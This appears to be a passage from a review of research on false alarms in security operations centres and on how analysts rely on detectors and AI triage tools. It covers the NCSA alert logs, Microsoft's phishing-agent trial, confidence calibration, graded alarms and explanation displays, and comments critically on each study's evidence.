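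Signatures also catch harmless activity when they are broad enough to cover many versions of an attack. Alahmadi and colleagues heard about a customer that sells a piece of furniture called a "drop table". The same words form a command that deletes data, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. The SOC could not switch the signature off, because a real attack might use those words.

Detectors that perform well in the laboratory may still produce these alerts in use. Yang and colleagues point out that researchers mostly develop them on public datasets, in which simulated attacks make up the dangerous traffic and everything else is harmless. Real networks also contain failed attacks and legitimate activity that looks exactly like an attack, and a detector trained only on the two clear-cut categories has no good way to handle either.

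### What "99% false positives" means

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven SOCs, five of them in Britain. In the survey, 14 agreed and two disagreed that their tools frequently produced false positives (false alarms). Twelve found the number of alerts from most intrusion detection systems overwhelming.

The figure in the paper's title comes from one lead analyst, who said, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". This is a personal estimate that the researchers did not check by counting alarms. It refers to the share of alarms that are false, which would mean a PPV of 1%, and not to the share of harmless events that the detector flags. Among other practitioners, one estimated that 1 in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, and another estimated 50 in 200.

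Most of the alarms in that 99% were probably technically correct. The interviewees distinguished false alarms, in which no security-related event has taken place, from what one of them called benign triggers, which are correct alarms about something the organisation has a legitimate reason to allow. For example, a signature may correctly detect that a computer runs an outdated version of Java with known weaknesses, but the company needs that version for an old program. Analysts will then have to close the same alarm every day.

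An analyst who dismisses a benign trigger may trust the detector completely. For example, the detector may correctly flag an old version of Java when the analyst already knows why it is there. A count of dismissed alerts is therefore even weaker evidence of under-trust in a SOC than at an airport. Dismissing these alerts is still risky, because the vulnerability is real and analysts may close the alert out of habit when an attacker is exploiting it.

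Yang and colleagues provide measurements that the interviews lack. They obtained 115.6 million network alerts that NCSA's monitoring program raised between 2018 and 2022 and worked with the centre's analysts to classify the 14.4 million from December 2020 onwards.

| Cause of the alert | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Attack attempts that failed | 3,948,645 | 27% |
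| Benign triggers | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

The positive predictive value (PPV) of these alerts depends on what counts as a threat. It is about 0.008%, or one alert in 13,000, if only successful attacks count, and at least 27% if failed attempts count too. Both figures are accurate, but neither means that the detector was wrong 99% of the time. Only the unknown group could include alarms about events that never took place, so these made up at most 24% of all alerts.

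The share of alerts linked to successful attacks also depends heavily on one incident. Three attacks produced the 1,114 alerts, and the server hijacking in November 2021 accounts for 1,101 of them. Without that incident, the total would have been 13 alerts in 14.4 million.

About three quarters of benign triggers came from outside security firms that NCSA had hired to test its defences, or from notices that the monitoring program had failed to record something. Others were harder to identify because nobody had documented the cause. The most persistent apparent attacker in the data, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a SOC member had set up to test the SOC's automatic blocking.

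That blocking system handled 45% of the alerts without an analyst, which left about 13,800 a day for a team of nine. Even if all nine worked every day and did nothing else, each would have had to judge about three alerts a minute through an eight-hour shift. At that volume, analysts cannot investigate every alert, however much they trust the detector, so they have to filter or group them.

NCSA's results may not apply to an ordinary company, because NCSA's network is unusually open and the figures leave out alerts from software on individual machines. But the results do show that the number of alerts is a poor guide to how many attacks the detector misses. Users or other sources revealed four of the 11 successful attacks without help from network alerts, so an analyst who took a lack of alerts as proof of safety would have missed all four.

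### Whether false alarms are the main problem

Kokulu and colleagues interviewed 18 SOC analysts and managers in six industries and reached a different conclusion. None considered false positives a major problem, though five were seriously concerned about the volume of unfiltered and unrelated alerts. The most common complaint was poor visibility, meaning the SOC did not know which devices were on the network or how they were connected.

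The disagreement with Alahmadi and colleagues is smaller than it appears, because the two studies measured different things. Alahmadi and colleagues asked whether tools frequently produce false positives, while Kokulu and colleagues reported whether practitioners saw them as a major issue. False positives can be frequent without being the worst part of the job. The term "false positive" also has no fixed meaning, so a practitioner who regards benign triggers as correct alarms may report few false positives and still complain about the number of alerts. Poor visibility makes benign triggers harder to dismiss, because an analyst who does not know what a server is for cannot tell whether its behaviour is legitimate.

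The samples also differed. Thirteen of Kokulu's 18 interviewees worked in SOCs inside the organisation they protected, while five of Alahmadi's seven SOCs served outside customers. Analysts who serve outside customers may have less access to those customers' records, and one engineer told Alahmadi that most of these analysts are afraid not to report an alarm. They pass on many doubtful alarms to be safe. A high rate of compliance in these SOCs may therefore reflect fear of blame more than trust in the detector.

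Both papers mention the 2013 theft of card data from the US retailer Target. Its new $1.6 million detection system flagged the attackers' malware, and a SOC in Bangalore passed the alarm to the main SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action. Staff had also switched off a function that could have deleted the malware automatically. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that staff may have been sceptical of the alarm, while Kokulu and colleagues say that the reasons for the inaction are unknown. The case shows that staff may not act on a correct alarm, but it is weak evidence that false alarms were the cause.

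### Correct verdicts without correct reasons

Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, tested how well analysts judge individual alerts, which interviews and logs do not show. The participants were 12 full-time analysts from one SOC in German-speaking Europe. They had 30 minutes to examine six cases, based on real alerts their SOC had handled weeks earlier, and could use their normal tools. The researchers classed four cases as false alarms, including a scheduled vulnerability scan. The other two, a machine trying to contact an attacker's server and a malicious script, were real threats. For each case, the analysts wrote down whether the alarm was true or false, and why.

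They gave the correct verdict in 60 of 72 judgements (83%), but gave an explanation that the researchers accepted in only 22 of those 60.

The 83% is less impressive than it sounds, since an analyst who called every alarm false would have scored 67%. Of the 24 judgements on the two real threats, 19 were correct, four dismissed the threat and one was left blank. The researchers list one case, a Windows connectivity check, as a false alarm, but in a footnote they call it a true alarm because the machine should never have produced that traffic. If it is counted as a true alarm, the analysts' score falls to 54 out of 72 (75%).

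Analysts explained their decisions best when one fact settled the question. All 12 recognised the vulnerability scan as harmless, and eight gave the correct reason, which was that the organisation's equipment list identified the machine as a scanner. Eleven correctly dismissed an alert caused by software developers' normal work, but only one could say why it was harmless. Some said it felt normal. For the real threats, some analysts copied the text of the alert as their explanation. The researchers rejected these explanations because they would apply equally well to a false alarm.

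Moosmann and colleagues conclude that the analysts relied mainly on intuition. That may be too strong, because people can recognise a pattern without being able to describe it, and these analysts had only about five minutes per case to investigate and write an answer. But an unexplained verdict is hard for a colleague to check, and a careful attacker will try to make an intrusion feel normal. Neither experience nor confidence reliably predicted good explanations. Many analysts complained that information was missing when it was available in the logs or the equipment list, so showing them more data might not have helped.

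The experiment measured skill, and the researchers did not vary the detector's reliability or ask how much the analysts trusted it. It is still relevant to trust because an analyst who cannot say why an alert is harmless has little basis for contradicting software that gives a fluent explanation for its verdict.

### Microsoft's trial of a phishing agent

Some companies now sell AI agents that recommend a verdict on each alert. Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent examines emails that employees report as suspicious, classifies each as malicious or not, and writes a short explanation. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested the agent with 167 professional analysts from outside Microsoft. Bono works for Microsoft, which ran the trial and has a commercial interest in the result.

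Each analyst classified 25 emails. A control group of 52 saw them in random order with no mention of AI. A group of 56 saw the emails the agent had flagged as malicious first, along with its verdicts and explanations. Another 59 saw the emails in the agent's order but did not know an agent was involved, which let Bono separate the benefit of the ordering from that of the verdicts.

The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails the trial drew from, so Bono created some. To make the agent appear to miss a phishing email, Bono changed the verdict to "not malicious" and attached an explanation suited to a similar harmless email. A fake Microsoft 365 message, for example, received the explanation for a real one. Each queue contained one missed phishing email and one harmless email with a "malicious" verdict. Bono told the analysts who saw the verdicts that "malicious" was correct about 80% of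 the time and "not malicious" about 95%, which matched the queue exactly.

| Agent's verdict | Analyst's response | With the agent | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | Also correct | 88% | 82% |
| "Not malicious", correct | Also correct | 86% | 65% |
| "Malicious", wrong | Also wrong | 54% | 48% |
| "Not malicious", wrong | Also wrong | 46% | 17% |

The control group judged the same kinds of email without seeing the agent's verdicts, which provides a baseline for how difficult those emails were. When the agent wrongly cleared a phishing email, analysts who saw its verdict missed the email nearly three times as often as the control group did. This is the clearest evidence in these SOC studies that a machine's mistake can lead professionals to miss a threat they would otherwise have caught.

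Bono emphasises the other kind of error, a wrong "malicious" verdict on a harmless email. Analysts who saw one were not significantly more likely to accept it than the control group, and Bono concludes that they did not "rubber-stamp" it. They also spent 53% more time on malicious emails, which suggests that they investigated them. But each analyst saw only one harmless email with a wrong verdict. With groups of this size, the six-point difference has a margin of error of about 19 points either way, so the trial could easily have missed a substantial effect.

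#### How the productivity figure arises

The trial's headline result is an estimate that analysts with the agent would find 6.5 times as many phishing emails per minute. The estimate is for the commercial product, in which the agent closes the emails it considers harmless and analysts review only the rest. Nobody in the trial worked this way, so Bono combined the analysts' results on flagged emails with the agent's verdicts on the others and assumed that the agent made no mistakes.

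The factor falls to 3.1 if a less accurate agent catches 80% of phishing emails, 80% of its "malicious" verdicts are correct, and a fifth of all reported emails are malicious. In both calculations, about 83% of the gain comes from not having to read the emails that the agent clears, and the other 17% comes from seeing its verdicts and explanations. Most of the productivity gain therefore doesn't depend on whether individual analysts trust the agent, because the SOC has already decided to let it clear emails without their review.

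Bono argues that this is the right decision, since analysts who review the cleared emails tend to agree with the agent. Based on the trial's results, however, their review would probably still be valuable. Suppose 100 phishing emails arrive and the agent flags 80. Analysts who see only those will confirm 88% of them, or about 70. If they also reviewed the emails the agent had cleared, they would catch 54% of the remaining 20, or about 11 more. Whether catching those 11 justifies reading all the cleared emails depends on how much time the SOC has and how much damage a successful phishing email could do.

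#### Whether the analysts relied on it too much

Analysts earned four points for identifying a phishing email and one for identifying a harmless one. Under those rules, an analyst with no other evidence should call an email malicious when the chance of phishing is above 20%. After a "not malicious" verdict, the chance was 5%, so accepting the verdict was reasonable.

An analyst who copied the agent every time would have scored 35 of the 40 available points. Bono's percentages imply an average of about 33 for the analysts who saw the verdicts and 29 for the control group. Relying on the agent therefore raised the analysts' scores, and always copying it would have raised them a little more. Payment also depended on speed, which gave analysts another reason to agree with the agent quickly.

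In a real SOC, the consequences of each kind of error may be very different. If missing a phishing email is more than 19 times as bad as wrongly flagging a harmless one, a 5% chance of phishing is enough to warrant a response, and accepting the agent's "not malicious" verdict without checking is over-reliance. The trial therefore shows that a wrong verdict influences analysts, but whether they rely on the agent too much depends on how harmful each error is to their organisation.

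The use of artificial mistakes also limits the result. Bono made sure the false explanations did not obviously conflict with the emails. A real agent's mistakes might contain clues that an analyst could notice, or might be even more convincing. The trial also used a version from before the product's general release, and newer versions may make fewer mistakes. Even then, analysts would not necessarily be better at catching the remaining ones, since they would have less reason to check.

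### Early experience and the AI label

The analysts in Microsoft's trial knew from the beginning how often the agent was right. In most workplaces, people have to learn this from experience. *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026) examined how their trust develops as they do. Participants worked through a sequence of alerts in a simulated SOC, with recommendations from an AI tool that was sometimes misleading.

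Participants who received a run of correct recommendations early on often came to accept the tool's advice almost automatically, deciding faster and disagreeing less often. Those who received misleading recommendations early on became sceptical and kept checking and overriding the tool even after its advice had improved. Participants also accepted confidently worded recommendations more readily.

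If this is right, two analysts could trust the same tool very differently because of what happened in their first hour with it. But the evidence is weak. Malamas and Koutras do not report the number of participants or any statistical test, and not all participants were SOC analysts. They also write that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, which is hard to reconcile with comparing people who encountered early errors to people who did not. If the order was the same, the two groups may have differed in whether they noticed the errors, or in how sceptical they were to begin with.

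People may also discount AI advice before they have used it. Van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, gave 57 master's students eight reports from the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre. The researchers varied whether the final recommendation appeared to come from a human expert or an AI. The students disagreed more often when they thought it came from an AI, although they did not consider the AI more biased. Students who knew more about security agreed with recommendations more often, while knowledge of machine learning made no difference.

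This looks like under-trust, because the label changed how people responded to a recommendation without changing its quality. Working analysts might not behave the same way. The students had no record of the AI's past performance, so it may have been reasonable for them to be more cautious about an unfamiliar program than about a national agency's expert. The researchers call for experiments with experienced professionals.

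Another student study points towards over-reliance, but less directly than its conclusions suggest. In *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025) held two focus groups with 21 master's students in total. Eleven answered security questions unaided, and ten could use a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The students with an LLM mostly did better. For example, 88% of them recognised a legitimate email as harmless, compared with 18% of the unaided group.

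Students who used an LLM also gave more similar answers. When asked to match defences to threats, all of them paired backup systems with ransomware, while the unaided students spread their choices over four threats. Similar answers are useful when the model is right, but if it is wrong, a whole team may make the same mistake. On one of the hardest questions, several students with an LLM chose the wrong defence.

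Pekaric and colleagues warn that LLMs can increase automation bias, especially among less resilient users. They base this partly on a questionnaire about how well people recover from stress. Scores correlated strongly with accuracy in the LLM group (r = 0.86) and less strongly in the unaided group (r = 0.49), but with groups of 10 and 11 students, that difference could easily be chance. The researchers also inferred over-reliance without measuring it, since they did not record what advice each student received or whether they followed wrong advice.

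### What practitioners fear

SOC staff expect over-reliance on LLMs to become a serious problem. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners who had used LLMs, from 17 organisations, between January 2025 and April 2026. They asked participants to rate five risks, including invented information and leaks of confidential data. Over-reliance received the highest rating in almost every interview.

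The main concern was missed attacks. A false alarm wastes an analyst's time, but if an LLM dismisses a real attack and nobody checks, the intruder stays in the network. One security chief described the change as "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks", which gave the paper its title.

A few participants admitted that they did not always check LLM output. They blamed time pressure, tiredness, growing familiarity and the coherent reasons LLMs can give for wrong answers. One SOC manager said that people could find that the tool works, skip one review because it is easier, and then skip more, until the LLM is making decisions that nobody has formally handed over to it.

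Most participants wanted LLMs to assist analysts without replacing them, but one company with more than 150,000 employees already uses an LLM to help automate its response to some alerts, such as those raised when an account logs in from two distant places within an impossibly short time. Many participants felt that competition left them little choice about adopting LLMs. Their judgement that LLMs were not yet ready for serious incident analysis may soon be outdated as the models improve.

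Most participants also thought LLMs should lean towards false positives and leave the final decision to people. This would reduce missed attacks but also lower the PPV and bring back the excess alerts that LLMs were supposed to reduce. Busy analysts might then skip more checks, which is how participants expected over-reliance to begin.

Some participants argued that only experts can reliably spot an LLM's mistakes, although the tools seem most useful to junior staff. In Microsoft's trial, however, analysts with less than a year's experience found 8–9 percentage points more of the phishing emails than their colleagues did, perhaps because junior staff handle such emails more often. Recent practice at a task may matter more than seniority for catching errors.

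These interviews show what practitioners worry about, but not how often it happens. The researchers put over-reliance on the list of risks, and people may hesitate to admit that they skip checks. Among these studies, only Microsoft's trial recorded how professional analysts behaved when an AI's verdict was wrong. Moosmann and colleagues observed professionals working without AI advice, and the NCSA logs record alerts but not what each analyst thought of them. The evidence that people over-rely on AI verdicts is stronger than the evidence that they under-trust them, but it comes mainly from Microsoft's trial of its own agent. The evidence for under-trust comes from students and from a simulation with few reported details.

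### Delegation, audits and feedback

A SOC could reduce the risk by delegating gradually, letting an agent close one type of alert at a time as its record improves. It could also audit a sample of the alerts the agent has closed, and pass analysts' findings to the detection engineers who write and adjust the rules. None of the studies discussed here compares SOCs with and without these measures. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI for screening alerts and found that only a small number had tested a system in a working SOC.

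NCSA's experience offers some indirect evidence about auditing. Its automatic blocking system acts only on patterns in which the SOC has high confidence, yet when Yang and colleagues examined the alerts it had handled, about 39% were benign triggers, some of them from security firms the centre had hired. The researchers do not report whether the blocks did any harm, but the result shows that even a cautious system can be wrong about why an alert occurred, and that a SOC may not discover this until someone reviews the alerts.

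Microsoft's trial suggests that an audit would reveal more of an agent's mistakes if the auditor could not see the agent's verdicts. Suppose an agent has cleared 1,000 emails and 5% of them are phishing, as in the trial. A random sample of 100 would contain about five phishing emails. Judging by the trial's results, analysts would catch two or three of them if they could see the agent's verdicts and about four if they could not. Hiding the verdicts takes no extra work, but the trial did not test audits, and analysts might behave differently if they knew that their job was to find errors.

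Feedback to detection engineers is already normal practice in many SOCs. Alahmadi and colleagues describe teams that review alarms with their customers and adjust the rules that produce too many unwanted ones. Analysts trusted alarms from rules they had designed for their own organisation more than unexplained alarms from commercial products. That trust may be justified, because such rules can account for the organisation's habits, but the researchers did not measure whether those alarms were more often right.

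Feedback also helped NCSA detect a kind of misuse that its alerts had missed. An intruder used a stolen account to mine cryptocurrency on the centre's computers, and no network alert revealed it. The SOC wrote new rules, and an alert later led to the discovery of someone using an internal account for the same purpose. Alerts also fell from about 135,000 a day between 2018 and 2020 to about 25,000 a day from December 2020. Better rules may have contributed, but the earlier period included an exceptional wave of scanning by infected devices, so it is unclear from the logs how much of the reduction came from the SOC's changes.

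Gradual delegation has the least evidence behind it, and it could backfire if a SOC starts with the easiest alerts. Analysts would then see a long run of correct verdicts, which led participants in Malamas and Koutras's simulation to accept advice almost automatically. Before delegating more, a SOC could test for this by inserting known phishing emails among the ones an agent has cleared and checking whether analysts still find them. Airports do something similar when they project images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

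## Experiments on showing operators how reliable a detector is

Airport screeners in Huegli's miscue experiment knew the detector's hit and false alarm rates, and analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial knew how often each of the agent's verdicts was correct. Researchers provide such figures because they expect them to help people follow reliable alarms and question less reliable ones. But everyone who used the automation in these two experiments received the figures, so the results cannot show whether the figures helped. Other experiments have tested this by giving different groups different information.

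Experiments can give operators several kinds of information about a detector's reliability. Overall reliability is the share of all verdicts, alarms and silences together, that are correct. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alarms that are correct, and the negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of silences that are correct. The hit rate is the share of real threats that raise an alarm, and the correct rejection rate is the share of harmless cases that raise none. These figures are all averages, whereas a confidence score applies to a single alarm and an explanation gives the evidence behind it.

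### Predictive values and hit rates

In *Not all information is equal*, Du, Huang and Yang (2019) compared three of these forms at the University of Michigan. Sixty students did a simulated surveillance task. They used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a crosshair, which stood for steering a swarm of drones, and looked for a person in photos from the drones. A detector announced "Danger" when it found someone. The students could see only one display at a time, so they had to let the circle drift while they checked the photos.

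Each student used a weaker detector (d' of 1.5) for 50 trials and a better one (d' of 3) for another 50. Fifteen trials in each set contained a threat. The weaker detector produced these results:

| | Threat | No threat |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 13 | 11 |
| Silence | 2 | 24 |

One group learned the detector's overall reliability, which was 74% (37 correct verdicts out of 50). Another learned its predictive values, which were 54% for alarms (13 of 24 were real) and 92% for silences (24 of 26 were correct). The third group learned the detector's hit rate of 87% (13 of 15) and correct rejection rate of 69% (24 of 35).

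The third pair of figures is easy to misread. A student who takes 87% as the chance that an alarm is real will trust alarms too much, and one who takes 69% as the chance that a silence is correct will doubt silences too much. To work out the right figures, students would need the base rate, which the researchers did not give them, and would have to do a calculation that most people find hard.

Du and colleagues measured reliance as the share of silences after which a student neither checked the photos nor reported a threat.

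| Information given | Reliance, weaker detector | Reliance, better detector | Points per trial, weaker | Points per trial, better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall reliability | 47% | 80% | 10.6 | 12.2 |
| Predictive values | 84% | 91% | 11.0 | 12.2 |
| Hit and correct rejection rates | 38% | 60% | 9.9 | 11.4 |

The group shown hit and correct rejection rates scored significantly lower than the other two. Its reliance on the detector was low, as one would expect if students took the correct rejection rate to be the chance that the detector was right when it was silent. The form of information did not significantly affect how accurately students detected threats, how much they said they trusted the detector, or how often they reported a threat without checking. The higher scores came from better tracking, because students who accepted the detector's silences spent less time looking at empty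 photos.

Du and colleagues treat the NPV as the ideal level of reliance, which means that a student whose detector is right in 92% of silences should check 8% of them. This is probability matching, the strategy that scored badly in Manzey's experiments. The student can't tell which silences are wrong, so checking 8% at random would find very few of the missed threats. Checking after a silence from the weaker detector gained at most about 0.4 points on average (five points in two cases out of 26), and the groups' scores suggest that each check lowered the tracking score by several points. The best strategy was therefore to accept every silence. The group shown predictive values still came closest to doing so, so the researchers' conclusion holds despite the wrong benchmark.

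Overall reliability was a reasonable guide here because threats appeared in 30% of trials, but it can mislead people when threats are rare. In an example from Du and colleagues, a "95% reliable" airport detector correctly classifies 95% of threats and 95% of harmless bags. Because only 1% of bags contain a threat, just 16% of its alarms are real.

Predictive values avoid this problem, but they must be recalculated wherever the base rate differs, and a low PPV could make operators less willing to respond. Airport screeners who learned that only 4% of explosives alarms were real might dismiss even more of them, although a missed bomb is bad enough to justify searching every bag that sets off an alarm. The Michigan experiment did not test such low values, and its participants risked losing only a few points.

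### Alarms that report how sure they are

With a PPV of 54%, the operator still can't tell the 13 real alarms from the 11 false ones. A likelihood alarm is meant to help by grading its alerts, for example "danger" for strong evidence and "warning" for weaker evidence. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, explain that ordinary on-or-off alarms produce so many false alarms that operators either ignore them, which is unsafe, or check every one, which takes time from other work. Graded alarms should direct operators' attention to the cases that most need it.

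Zhou tested this in the Tsinghua University experiment on subway X-ray screening. The study had 18 graduate students in three groups of six. The groups' aids were correct for 70%, 80% and 90% of bags, respectively. Every student judged 100 images with a binary alarm ("danger" or "safe") and 100 with a likelihood alarm, which added "warning" and "possible safe" for less certain cases. The table gives the expected results for the most reliable aid.

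| Alarm type and message | Bags with an item | Harmless bags | Share with an item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, "danger" | 27 | 7 | 79% |
| Binary, "safe" | 3 | 63 | 5% |
| Likelihood, "danger" | 24 | 3 | 89% |
| Likelihood, "warning" | 3 | 4 | 43% |
| Likelihood, "possible safe" | 2 | 7 | 22% |
| Likelihood, "safe" | 1 | 56 | 2% |

The likelihood alarm contains all the information in the binary alarm and more, so a person who used it perfectly could never do worse than with the binary alarm. But at 90% reliability, the students' average d' with the likelihood alarm was 1.87, well below the aid's own 2.56. With the binary alarm, the same six students did about 11% better than the aid alone. At 70% and 80% reliability, performance with the two alarm types did not differ significantly.

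Zhou suggests that the extra messages confused and stressed people who could have done well by simply following the aid. This is hard to reconcile with the size of the drop. If the students favoured neither answer, a d' of 1.87 corresponds to about 17 errors per 100 bags, compared with about eight for the binary alarm. Only 16 bags in 100 received a "warning" or "possible safe" message. The students would have had to misjudge more than half of those bags to produce the extra errors, unless they also did worse on bags with the familiar messages.

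Chance is another possible explanation, since one or two unusual students can shift the average of a group of six. Zhou also excluded a student for being less accurate than the aid, although this was one of the outcomes the experiment was meant to measure. Zhou recommends likelihood alarms for less reliable systems and binary alarms or automated decisions for more reliable ones. The advice about less reliable systems rests mainly on trust ratings and interviews, in which students with the 70% aid said they wanted more information. Their detection results do not show an advantage for the likelihood alarm.

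#### Ignoring the grades

Larger experiments had already found that people can do worse with an aid than the aid would do alone. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) reports three experiments in which a total of 113 people judged whether images of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange, with help from an aid that was right 93% of the time. In two experiments, the aid gave its answer and a number for the strength of the evidence, such as "Orange 2.14". In the other, it gave only the answer.

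Participants improved with the aid but were right only about 90% of the time, so they would have done better by copying it. The aid's numerical ratings made no detectable difference, even though they were very informative. If the two colours were equally common, a rating of 2.14 meant odds of about 600 to 1 in favour of the aid's answer, while a rating of 0.2 meant odds of less than 2 to 1. Participants could have followed the aid when the rating was high and looked harder when it was low.

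Bartlett and McCarley calculated how well a person could do by weighting both sources of evidence correctly. If the person and the aid make their errors independently, the combined sensitivity is

d'(combined) = √(d'(person)² + d'(aid)²)

Sensitivity (d') was about 2 for an unaided participant and 3 for the aid. Optimally combining their judgments would give a d' of about 3.6, or 96% correct, but participants using the aid reached only about 2.5. Their sensitivity was closest to that of someone who defers to the aid on a random 93% of trials, although their pattern of answers did not match that strategy.

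The participants may have ignored the ratings because nobody had told them what a value such as 2.14 meant in terms of probability. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley (2019) tested this in three further experiments by presenting the evidence as likelihood ratios, confidence ratings, words, or words with a visual scale. Performance was similar with every format and remained well below the ideal.

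Bartlett and McCarley list several other studies that found benefits from graded alarms, including a 1988 experiment with a four-level alarm and the one by Wiczorek and Manzey. They also list studies that found no benefit, among them Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk's *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, which compared binary alarms with three-stage and four-stage ones. A difference between tasks may explain part of the disagreement. Wiczorek and Manzey's participants had another task to do, so a graded alarm could help them decide when to leave it. Bartlett and McCarley's participants had no other task and looked at every image anyway. The Michigan results fit this explanation, since better information about the detector helped students with their tracking but not with finding threats.

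### Making a confidence score match the evidence

A score of 0.8 is useful as a probability only if about 80% of the alarms with that score are real. When this holds for every score, statisticians call the detector well calibrated. They test this by grouping alarms by score and comparing each group's average score with its share of real threats. This is separate from whether a person's trust in the detector is calibrated.

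Many machine-learning models give scores that are too high or too low, and engineers can correct the scores without retraining the model. Platt scaling converts raw scores to probabilities using an S-shaped curve fitted to cases with known answers. Isotonic regression fits a series of rising steps instead. Neither method makes a detector much better at telling threats from harmless cases, because both keep alerts in nearly the same order.

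A calibrated score can also become wrong when the detector moves to a new setting. Suppose engineers calibrate it on data in which half of the cases are attacks, so that a score of 0.8 means the odds of an attack are 4 to 1. If only 1% of cases are attacks in actual use, and nothing else changes, the odds fall to 4 to 99. The detector still gives the case a score of 0.8, but the probability of an attack is only about 4%.

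Confidence scores that are too low can also harm decisions. In the experiments reported in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), people who saw under-confident scores rejected more of the AI's good advice and gained less accuracy from it.

#### Matching the display to the cost of errors

When an analyst should act depends partly on how much harm each kind of error would do, so even a well-calibrated score is not enough to decide. In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) propose showing the analyst a calibrated probability, a label for how uncertain it is, and a recommendation that weighs the harm from each kind of error.

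They base the recommendation on the response threshold, c / (c + L). They assume that missing an attack is 10 times as bad as escalating a harmless alert, which gives a threshold of 1/11, or about 9%. To test the proposal, they applied three fixed rules to the scores that two standard machine-learning models gave to records of network traffic. Each rule stood for an analyst using a different display.

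| | Verdict only | Raw score | Calibrated score and recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated analyst escalates at | 0.5 or above | 0.7 or above | 0.09 or above |
| Logistic regression: missed attacks | 23,693 | 32,490 | 2,286 |
| Logistic regression: false alarms | 12,959 | 9,285 | 20,396 |
| Logistic regression: total cost | 249,889 | 334,185 | 43,256 |
| Random forest: missed attacks | 27,400 | 27,509 | 77 |
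| Random forest: false alarms | 12,034 | 7,681 | 18,007 |
| Random forest: total cost | 286,034 | 282,771 | 18,777 |

In a simulation with no human analysts, the proposed display reduces the cost to between a sixth and a fifteenth of its level when only the verdict is shown. Chowdhury and Tanvir assume that analysts who see raw scores will escalate only at 0.7 or above, and that analysts who see a recommendation will always follow it. Their planned study with 40 students and practitioners would test those assumptions.

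The simulation also changes the threshold and the calibration together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Much of the improvement probably comes from the lower threshold, since escalating more alerts is bound to catch more attacks. The uncertainty label had no effect, because the extra rule it triggers escalates alerts with a probability between 0.45 and 0.55, which are already above the 9% threshold. Chowdhury and Tanvir conclude that showing misaligned scores makes triage worse, but with the random forest, showing them led to a slightly lower cost than showing the verdict alone.

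False alarms also rose by 50% or more under the proposed rule. The cost formula gives every wasted investigation the same weight, but in a SOC that already has more alerts than its analysts can examine, additional false alarms could delay the investigation of real attacks. The true threshold may therefore be higher than 9%.

### Explanations for analysts and drone operators

An explanation could help an operator judge an individual alarm by showing what it is based on. But it describes why the model produced a result, and those reasons can be clear even when the result is wrong. To find out whether explanations improve trust calibration, researchers need to record what people do when the detector is right and when it is wrong.

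*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) does not separate the two. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, had 12 analysts and 12 students sort simulated alerts with four kinds of explanation. Accuracy was 65% with confidence bars, 71% with short written reasons, 78% with counterfactuals (descriptions of what would have changed the verdict), and 82% with a confidence bar that opened to show reasons. Each person saw only four alerts with each kind of explanation, and no group worked without explanations.

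The study also reports that "trust calibration" rose from 54 out of 100 with the confidence bars to 78 with the combined display. The score comes from a questionnaire about how much people trusted the system, so a higher score would mean worse calibration if the extra trust was unwarranted. Rajhans writes that novices tended to accept the written reasons uncritically, but the published results do not show how often they followed wrong advice.

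Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, asked 57 people with some experience of AI to check 20 alerts about possible cyberattacks on drones. The detector was right about 14 and wrong about six. One group saw only the detector's verdict. A second could explore dashboard charts that showed how much each measurement had contributed to the verdict and how a different value would have changed it. A third could ask a chatbot for the same information, which it gave in ordinary language.

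The researchers recorded each participant's answer before and after using the interface, so they could separate warranted reliance from blind reliance. Warranted reliance means switching from a wrong first answer to the detector's correct one. Self-reliance means keeping a correct first answer when the detector is wrong, so low self-reliance is a sign of blind reliance.

| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
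|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that agreed with the detector | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Wrong first answers corrected when the detector was right | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Correct first answers kept when the detector was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Correct final answers | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both kinds of explanation raised accuracy, mostly by making people agree with the detector more often. Someone who always copied the detector would have scored 70%, about the same as the chatbot group. When the detector was wrong, participants using the chatbot abandoned almost nine in ten of their correct first answers. Committing to an answer first is a common safeguard against over-reliance, but it did not protect these participants.

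Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's fluent answers discouraged people from examining the evidence, while the dashboard made them look at the data. The contrast with the verdict-only group is strong. The difference between the chatbot and the dashboard is less certain, because with 19 people in each group, the 18-point gap in self-reliance has a margin of error of at least 24 points. The paper reports only tests across all three groups.

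The researchers also mixed confident and hesitant verdicts so that the detector's confidence did not indicate whether it was right. This made participants depend on the explanations, but it also removed a cue that a well-calibrated detector would have provided. To reduce blind reliance, Nguyen and colleagues propose that when the model's confidence is low, the interface should require operators to match the AI's claim to a particular pattern in the data before acting on it. They have not tested this, and it would not catch mistakes that the model makes with high confidence.

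### Telling people about a detector's limits

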